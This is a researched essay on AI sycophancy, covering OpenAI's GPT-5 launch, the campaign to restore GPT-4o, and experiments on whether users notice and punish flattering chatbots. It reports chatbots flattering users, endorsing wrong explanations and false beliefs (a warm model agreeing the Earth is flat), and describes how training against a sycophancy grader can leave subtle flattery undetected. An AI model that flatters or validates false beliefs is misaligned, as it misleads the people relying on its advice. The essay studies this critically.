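On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. The company had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, so the change went further than the April rollback, which had only restored an earlier version that also flattered users. Many users complained and asked for GPT-4o back, and about a day later OpenAI agreed to return it to paying subscribers. These complaints had the opposite effect from those in April, which had led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model.

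### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report published on launch day, describes how the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored the model's responses in conversations typical of real use for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company also collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught GPT-5 not to.

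In its main test, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that could draw out sycophantic replies. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. These scores seem to be the share of replies that were sycophantic, since the launch post gives GPT-4o's result as 14.5% of replies. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users in early A/B tests, and found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

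A 69% fall is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not give the underlying rate among real users. The fall could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

It is also risky to train a model against a sycophancy score and then judge it by one. If the same grader produced both scores, the test would miss any flattery the grader had missed in training, much as Adler had feared in the spring.

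The café example shows how far the two could differ. Suppose the company again gives users' approval a weight of 0.6, and the model can now give the woman a candid answer, an openly flattering one or a subtly flattering one. Users like both kinds of flattery equally. The company deducts 0.2 from the score of any answer its grader detects as sycophantic, but the grader detects only open flattery.

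| Answer | Reward before | Share before | Reward with the penalty | Share with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 18% | 0.70 | 28% |
| Openly flattering | 0.78 | 41% | 0.58 | 9% |
| Subtly flattering | 0.78 | 41% | 0.78 | 63% |

By the grader's count, sycophancy falls by about four-fifths, but the share of answers that flatter her in either way falls only from 82% to 72%. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's grader may be much better than this one, but the company has not published enough for anyone to check.

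Tests by outsiders suggest that a good part of the improvement was real. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT itself, whereas most researchers use the API, the connection through which programs reach a model, because it is cheaper. The team had another AI play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas, pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns, and asked two research assistants to grade every reply. Over 14 conversations with each model, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on a combined measure of sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic, and it was only slightly better at helpful behaviors such as pushing back or calming the user down. The sample is small and the graders agreed only moderately, but the gap is wide.

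In October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford also compared the models. One of the psychiatrists told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### The protest

OpenAI gave ordinary users no warning that it would remove the older models. They disappeared from each account when it received GPT-5, as Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Many users complained on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. One said they did not need a better coding model and relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay. Another, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and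 had a warmth that felt human, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

Around midday California time on 8 August, Altman replied on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. By 12 August every paying user had it in the menu, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, Roytburg reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025).

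Some users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit as well as voice, and there had been little sign of exit in April. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, who could cancel, whereas in April it had completed the rollback for free users first. The cost of running old models may also have mattered, since Altman cited it as the reason for keeping GPT-4.5, another old model, on the most expensive individual plan.

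Free users stayed on GPT-5. They were the great majority of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users by then, so the protest left OpenAI's correction in place for most people.

It is also unclear how many of the protesters missed the flattery. Some had lost a working routine, or a model other than GPT-4o. Many disliked having software choose a model for them. That software broke on launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison, 2025). Altman responded to these complaints with higher usage limits and a promise to show which model was replying.

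People can grieve for a chatbot that never had a reputation for flattery. On 2 August, five days before GPT-5 came out, some 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral after Anthropic shut down its Claude 3 models. One mourner wondered whether everything about who they were was "downstream" of talking to one of the models. Platformer, which describes the event, concluded that companies should give people several months to move from one model to another.

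OpenAI faced a harder problem with people who depended on GPT-4o for personal advice. Days before the launch, it had written that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relays, agreed with taking greater care but pointed out that losing such help without warning could hurt someone who relied on it. Altman described an attachment "different and stronger" than people had felt to earlier technologies. That attachment made it risky either to remove GPT-4o abruptly or to leave it in place.

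### "Good question"

On 15 August, a week after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. The company said users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", not flattery, and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide reproduced the post in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

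Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* complained that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer on OpenAI's forum was annoyed that replies had started to include "Great question!"

The distinction OpenAI wanted to draw is reasonable, but it depends on when the model gives praise. A teacher who says "good question" to a student who asked one is being accurate and kind. If she says it to everyone, students learn nothing about their questions from it, and a student who asks a muddled question may think it was a good one. OpenAI could have shown which kind of praise GPT-5 gave by asking it good and bad questions and comparing how often it praised each, but it published no such test with the announcement.

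### What people preferred when they did not know the model

The most vocal Reddit users may not have represented users at large. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI laboratories, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice or venting. Each prompt went to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the evaluators compared the replies without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

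This preference is weak, although Surge describes it as clear. With 850 conversations, a gap of at least five points would appear about one time in eight even if people liked the models equally. Surge also tested the models through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did in ChatGPT. They also found that one API model reversed its behaviour within two months. Surge's evaluators may therefore have used a more flattering GPT-4o than the one subscribers were asking for.

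The reasons evaluators gave are more useful than the totals. They flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, and those who noticed it often disliked it. One evaluator had described going on many dates without success. This person preferred GPT-5, which suggested asking trusted friends for feedback, to GPT-4o, which said they were "worthy of love, just as you are". People instead liked GPT-4o for its human phrasing and sensitivity to their mood. One wrote that it was like talking to a friend who gave "genuine, very insightful advice".

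That comment could support either interpretation of the campaign for GPT-4o. It may describe warm and honest help, but a user could easily have written the same thing after subtle sycophancy.

### "Code Orange" and "code red"

By October, OpenAI's managers saw GPT-5's manner as a commercial problem. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

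Altman publicly announced a change of course on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). He said the company had since been able to "mitigate" the serious issues. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* reported that OpenAI would release a version within weeks whose personality could behave "more like what people liked about 4o". Users who wanted a chatbot that acted like a friend or used many emoji would be able to have one.

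Altman argued, fairly, that making everyone's assistant colder to protect a small minority makes it worse for everyone else, and that a safeguard aimed at that minority would be better. By then OpenAI had released an update that it said made ChatGPT better at recognising distress. But his argument covers only people in crisis. The woman with the café is well, and she could still lose her savings to an assistant that is too agreeable.

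OpenAI had already offered four optional personalities with GPT-5: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. At the launch, it said all four met its internal standard for sycophancy. By November, customers could choose labels such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". An update that month also made the default model warmer, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

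On 1 December, just after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, Altman raised the alarm to "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents. In his memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

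Altman also wanted the company to be at the top of LM Arena, the public voting site, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The phrases made public do not support so strong a reading. User signals can also show which answers were wrong or too long, and OpenAI now had a sycophancy score to balance against those signals in training. The effect on sycophancy would depend on how heavily OpenAI weighted each, and on how much the score missed. Still, seven months after blaming an extra reward based on users' clicks for the sycophantic April update, the company was trying to learn more from those clicks.

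### Did less flattery cost ChatGPT its users' time?

One might conclude from Turley's message that people drifted away because ChatGPT had stopped flattering them, and some figures seem to support this. Grant, who works for Apptopia, a firm that tracks phone use for investors, reports in *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* that the average US user's time in the ChatGPT app peaked at 28 minutes a day on 30 July 2025 and had fallen to 20.5 minutes by late October. Among Generation Z the fall was steeper, from 31 minutes to 18.

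The April rollback is a poor explanation for the decline. Time per day peaked three months after OpenAI replaced HH with the earlier version, GG, so the return to GG did not drive people away. GG was also flattering, which makes GPT-5, released eight days after the peak, the more likely cause.

The rest of the timing fits less well. Grant reports in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that ChatGPT's number of daily users worldwide kept growing until about 10 September and then levelled off. He dates the slowdown in engagement to about mid-September. Users over 45 cut their time sharply only from 25 September. By then GPT-5 had been the default for seven weeks, and OpenAI had made it warmer in its second week. A change in tone that annoyed people on Reddit within hours might take longer to change habits, but it is hard to see why it would affect older users so suddenly in late September.

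Other events in September could explain the slowdown. Nano Banana, an image generator in Google's Gemini app, was very popular, and Meta launched a feed of AI-made videos. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on the last day of the month. The proportion of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, an AI search service, had doubled since July but was still small. The academic year had also begun, which ought to increase students' use of ChatGPT, but they may do schoolwork on laptops, and Apptopia's figures are for mobile devices. An earlier plateau, from mid-December 2024 to mid-January 2025, had ended on its own.

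Growth lowers the average too, because latecomers tend to be less keen. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April to 700 million in August and 800 million by early October. This can't be the whole explanation, however. If the 700 million had gone on averaging 28 minutes and the 100 million newcomers had spent no time at all, the average would still have been 24.5 minutes. (The calculation applies worldwide growth to an American average, so it is only a rough check.)

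Time spent in the app is also an odd measure of an assistant's worth, because someone who gets a good answer sooner will spend less time there. People were also opening the app less often, which is harder to explain by efficiency, unless better answers meant they didn't have to come back with the same question.

GPT-5's manner may have contributed to the fall, but Apptopia's figures cannot show how much. Search Engine Land lists two complaints besides coldness, that the model was worse at simple tasks and that it was too cautious. Either could have reduced visits to OpenAI even if the model had been as flattering as before.

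OpenAI could probably answer the question from its own records. Its 69% and 75% figures come from A/B tests before the launch, in which some users got GPT-5 and others stayed on GPT-4o. Those tests would ordinarily have recorded how often each group came back. If the GPT-5 group returned less often, OpenAI could compare users who had received many sycophantic replies from GPT-4o with users who had received few. It has published the results for sycophancy but not the results for return visits.

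### The loss of market share

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia figures reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

The two snapshots are a year apart, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for seven of those months. A falling share also doesn't have to mean falling use. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over the same year, and one in five people who used AI apps now used more than one.

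Web traffic shows the timing better, and it counts against the theory that people left because ChatGPT was cold. Visits to ChatGPT's site peaked in October, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They fell in November and December, when OpenAI was making the chatbot warmer, and partly recovered in January. Visits to Gemini's site grew by 28% in December alone, after Google released Gemini 3 and a much-admired new image generator. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, called Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth.

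OpenAI continued to lose consumers to Gemini in the spring, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), while Anthropic put pressure on its sales to businesses. In August 2026 Altman said the company had fallen behind because of missteps in "product direction" and in research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Product direction could include GPT-5's personality, but pretraining research has little to do with it.

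These losses could push OpenAI towards flattery even if tone played no part in them. A company losing to rivals with better image generators may look for whatever it can change quickly, and a chatbot's tone is much quicker to change than its abilities.

### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, but users got 15 days. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The launch version of GPT-5, which people had found cold, was due to be removed on the same day as GPT-4o.

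The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could select the model, but OpenAI appears to have calculated the share from all users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI used ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as the total, 0.1% would be 800,000 people every day.

Most people also never change a default, even for something better. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Altman showing that, before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used one of OpenAI's more capable reasoning models on a given day. By comparison, usage of perhaps 2% is not negligible for an old model that OpenAI was no longer promoting. People who kept choosing GPT-4o presumably cared about it a good deal.

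OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. It expected some users to be frustrated and said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. That may have been its only reason, but by then GPT-4o was also the subject of several wrongful-death suits, which the announcement does not mention. The protesters' campaign had succeeded in a day in August but did not keep the model available permanently, and its lasting effect was to change the models that replaced GPT-4o.

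### Can a chatbot be warm without flattering?

On one interpretation, pressure from customers moved ChatGPT back towards flattery. GPT-5 was measurably less sycophantic, and OpenAI conceded at its launch that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. People complained, some said they had cancelled, and within months the company was promising them something like the old personality and studying their clicks again. The sequence is discouraging because each step was a sensible response to customers.

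The other interpretation is that people wanted warmth and continuity, which a company can supply without flattery. Users asked for advance notice, their old routines and a less impersonal chatbot, and hardly anyone asked OpenAI for false praise. When warmer models arrived, most of GPT-4o's remaining users seem to have moved on without another widespread protest, although many would have done so simply because the default changed.

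The disagreement is mainly about whether a model can, in practice, be made warmer without becoming less honest. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told an AI to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained the models on the rewritten responses and asked them questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

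The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who is feeling low says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply kindly corrects them, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

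Part of this is inaccuracy rather than sycophancy, since the warm models did worse even when there was no belief to agree with. The gap was 6.8 points on bare questions and 12.1 points on questions with both an emotional remark and a mistaken belief, so a little under half of the larger gap appeared only when those were added.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested for other causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but that accounted for little of the difference in error rates. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, after which error rates stayed roughly level or fell. Telling a model to be warm through the system prompt had a similar effect to warmth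 training, but a weaker and less consistent one.

A company that trained for warmth and ran only the usual tests would therefore have missed the damage, much as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in April 2025. But the experiment covered only training for warmth alone, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method would have the same result. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether either would preserve both qualities.

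OpenAI says it made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August without making it more sycophantic. If that is true, the trade-off is avoidable, at least for a change that the company called subtle. But the evidence is an internal test that OpenAI has not published, and the company was under pressure to please people who missed GPT-4o.

Most of the users who asked for GPT-4o back seem to have wanted warmth and continuity, judging by their stated reasons and by the dislike of overt flattery among Surge's evaluators. Their influence can still be harmful, because a model trained only to sound warmer also tends to agree with users more, and users who asked for warmth will probably see the extra agreement as part of that warmth.

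In January 2026, OpenAI could have tested whether the remaining GPT-4o users stayed for its warmth or its sycophancy. It could have randomly assigned them to two equally warm models, one with a low sycophancy score and one with the same score as GPT-4o, and compared how many in each group stayed. If the numbers were equal, the company could have given users the warm companion they asked for and made it honest at no commercial cost.

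## Experiments on whether people notice flattery and mark it down

The first two conditions for market correction are that users notice flattery and that they dislike it. The campaign for GPT-4o didn't establish whether either holds. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers control how sycophantic each assistant is and then ask people what they think of it.

### Making the flattery more obvious

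*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people punish flattery once it becomes obvious. An AI model wrote replies to a user describing a conflict at work or in private life, at five levels of validation: criticising the user's view, staying neutral, politely supporting the user, taking their side and praising them, and glorifying them. About 1,000 people read a series of conflicts and replies and rated each reply on seven-point scales for trust, competence, warmth and sycophancy. The sycophancy scale used statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective."

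Participants found replies more sycophantic as the level of flattery rose, with an especially large jump between polite support and open side-taking. They rated the assistant as more trustworthy and competent when its replies were neutral or politely supportive than when they were critical, but both ratings fell at the two most flattering levels.

People noticed the flattery much more than they punished it. After allowing for other factors, the level of validation accounts for about 25% of the variation in how sycophantic the replies seemed, but less than 3% of the variation in trust or competence. This comparison is rough and comes from a standard conversion of Yu and Rau's test statistics.

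People also penalized flattery less in some private conflicts than at work. In conflicts about personal relationships, the most extravagant replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones. People may be most forgiving of flattery when they are hurt or angry, which is also when one-sided advice can end a friendship.

These ratings probably overstate how often people notice flattery in everyday use. The researchers supplied the conflicts, so participants had little of their own pride at stake. They also repeatedly asked participants in a questionnaire whether the assistant was trying to please them, a prompt that everyday users don't get.

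A very friendly manner can make people suspicious of a chatbot's agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Sun and Wang varied how friendly the chatbot was and whether it changed its position to suit the user. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports that agreement combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because users found it inauthentic or manipulative.

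*The Social Sycophancy Scale* divides perceived sycophancy into three parts, including excitement and obsequiousness. Excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the assistant, but obsequiousness was not. A company that followed its users' ratings would therefore have a reason to remove obsequiousness but keep excitement.

### Agreement that people take for fairness

Cheng and colleagues asked people about the quality of the advice, not whether the assistant was flattering them. In their first two experiments with participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, in the role of the person the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that backed them or took the forum's view. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or plain and machine-like. In the other, the researchers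 told some participants that a person had written the reply. In a third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
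|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so the sycophancy was subtle to them. Those who thought their adviser was more objective were also swayed more. General suspicion of AI did not protect people from being influenced. They gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI, but those replies influenced them just as much.

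Cheng and colleagues found one sign that a warm style can arouse suspicion. On the usual reading of their coefficients, agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was plain and by almost nothing when it was warm, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Warmth did not noticeably change how agreement affected quality ratings or people's willingness to return, which matter more to a company.

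In three experiments with 3,285 people in total, Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied political conversations with chatbots (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their beliefs. They also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, although the researchers had designed both kinds to be biased.

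*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments on how sycophantic chatbots affect people's opinions. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. Others chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones had the opposite effect.

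In an experiment with 1,500 people, advice from a measurably sycophantic model moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress.

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues separately tested two behaviors of sycophantic chatbots, giving one-sided facts and validating the user. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's side, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation contributed most to making the conversation enjoyable.

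Removing the effusive validation would therefore not stop a chatbot from misleading users through its choice of facts. But if people mainly enjoy the validation, a company might be able to give them both sides of a question in a kind tone and lose little of their goodwill.

Exposure to sycophancy can also make it harder to detect. After talking to sycophantic chatbots, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Their higher opinion of themselves will probably make the next compliment seem more accurate.

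### Students who blamed themselves

A preference for agreement is understandable in a personal or political dispute, where nobody can prove the chatbot wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a measurable result. In the study, 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs, both with four planted errors. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. When a student suggested a wrong explanation, the sycophantic chatbot usually endorsed it and the corrective one usually corrected it. When the student had no misconception, the two gave similarly accurate answers.

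With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

In interviews afterwards, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 had noticed nothing. Twelve of the 24 recalled real chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing, but eight of them missed the sycophancy in the experiment.

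The students could see their results because the program displayed its scores. They said that they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas. But several attributed any difference between the chatbots to their own questions. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. A user who reasons this way notices the bad outcome but has no complaint to make to the company.

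The sample is small. Seven of 24 students noticed, so the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference in the ratings. Both chatbots also received notes on the student's misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary assistant has no such notes, so even a candid one would help less. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap in performance was large.

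### What people compared the flattery with

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with one that disapproved of what users had done. Stanford University (2026) summarised the work by saying that users preferred the agreeable AI. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore don't show whether users liked flattery or disliked criticism.

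Naveed and Fain's comparison with an ordinary assistant helps to separate the two. In their first study, 200 people each discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the assistant told to put accuracy first 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary one neither raised nor lowered its ratings.

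The lack of a penalty seems to conflict with Yu and Rau's finding that extra flattery reduced trust. The assistants' behavior may explain the difference. In separate tests, Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic assistants each validated the user in 94% of replies. But when given the same quarrel told from each side, the strong version assured both people that they were not at fault in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild version and 25% for the ordinary assistant. A user who tells only their own side couldn't see this.

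People in Naveed and Fain's study also had more at stake, because they were defending their own opinions. Flattery may be easier to spot when it concerns a conflict a researcher made up. With about 50 people per assistant, though, the study could have missed a small penalty for sycophancy.

People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate assistant, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary one. It is unclear whether this was good for them, because the topics had no correct answers. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. Those with the accurate assistant ended up with emails of about the same quality as everyone else's. Since candour didn't measurably help them on this fairly easy task, it would be unfair to call their preference for a more agreeable assistant a mistake.

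Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. Bo and colleagues' results offer some hope that it was the delivery. Their corrective chatbot softened its corrections, for instance by calling a suggestion a "great idea" before pointing out the misconception, and students enjoyed it about as much as the sycophantic one. This may not carry over to personal advice, because being wrong about code is less painful than being wrong about a friend.

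### Longer use and real ratings

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that imagined disputes exaggerate the effects. Agreement had a smaller effect on every outcome when people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat than when they imagined a dispute. The effects all went in the same direction, though, and people in the live chat were 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

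Short trials also cannot show whether users tire of flattery over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, those using a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. When people were offered a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

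Three weeks is long enough to weaken the objection about first impressions, but too short to cover the months it might take someone to see a decision go wrong. The stated reason for the choice also matters, because people can value feeling understood without mistaking it for good advice. Telling them that a chatbot is sycophantic may therefore not change which one they choose.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or prompt actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at roughly one in 1,000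 to one in 10,000 conversations depending on the subject, according to Anthropic's summary.

The category is broader than sycophancy and includes, for example, Claude writing someone's romantic messages word for word. But in the conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these users sought validation and built on what Claude had confirmed, and few checked it against anything else.

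Sharma, McCain and colleagues then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This would be expected if users mistook validation for help, but the few people who rate conversations may not be typical. Risky conversations were also concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, where people may give a thumbs-up more often than they do after a failed attempt to fix code.

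The Decoder reports that approval ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on what Claude told them, except among people who had adopted false beliefs. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it immediately. "I should have listened to my own intuition," one wrote. In about 50 others, people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated, such as that others were conspiring against them. Most continued to hold these beliefs, although some had lost money or damaged relationships.

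The contrast fits the distinction between experience goods and credence goods. A man who sends a message and is blocked an hour later can judge the advice, and he knows where it came from. Someone who has accepted a false account of events will use it to interpret even the bad consequences. But the researchers could count regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation with Claude, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision after the conversation ended.

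### Users who do notice

Some people become skilled at detecting sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that some 54,000 users wrote on ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum between July and December 2025. Some users recognised stock phrases of praise. Others submitted a business idea they knew was weak, compared ChatGPT's answer with one from another company's model, or asked the same question in a different tone to see whether the answer changed.

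These methods can make subtle sycophancy obvious. If the woman with the café gave ChatGPT a hopeless plan and it praised that too, she would have good reason to doubt its praise for her real one. But she would only think to run this test if she already suspected a problem.

Even people who discuss sycophancy can misjudge it. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. If the user meant 2025, this is nearly the reverse of what happened. Another user blamed the old system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe, months after OpenAI had said that line was not the cause.

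Among users who noticed sycophancy, some learned to skip the compliments, some moved to a rival such as Grok, and some stopped using AI for anything emotional. One abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it rested on flattery. Roughly 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions meant to reduce sycophancy.

Others valued the behaviour. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative. People who had been through trauma, were isolated or had low self-esteem said that validation comforted them, and some credited it with saving their lives. A user who claimed to work in mental health argued that GPT-4o did more than compliment people, because it recognised how much effort it takes to seek help. Such recognition is ordinary kindness when it is accurate. Other users worried that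 constant validation encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends who disagreed with them.

These percentages are crude because they come from counting words on lists associated with each theme. The sample is also heavily self-selected, since Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using 73 terms related to sycophancy, and people who had never noticed any would seldom write such a post. Their study is good evidence of how people detect sycophancy and why some defend it, but it can't show what share of ChatGPT's users do either.

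### Which conditions for correction the results support

Users readily notice extravagant flattery, at least when a researcher asks about it. They often miss subtle flattery, even when it is ruining their work and they know that chatbots can behave this way. The condition that users notice the defect therefore holds fairly well only for overt sycophancy.

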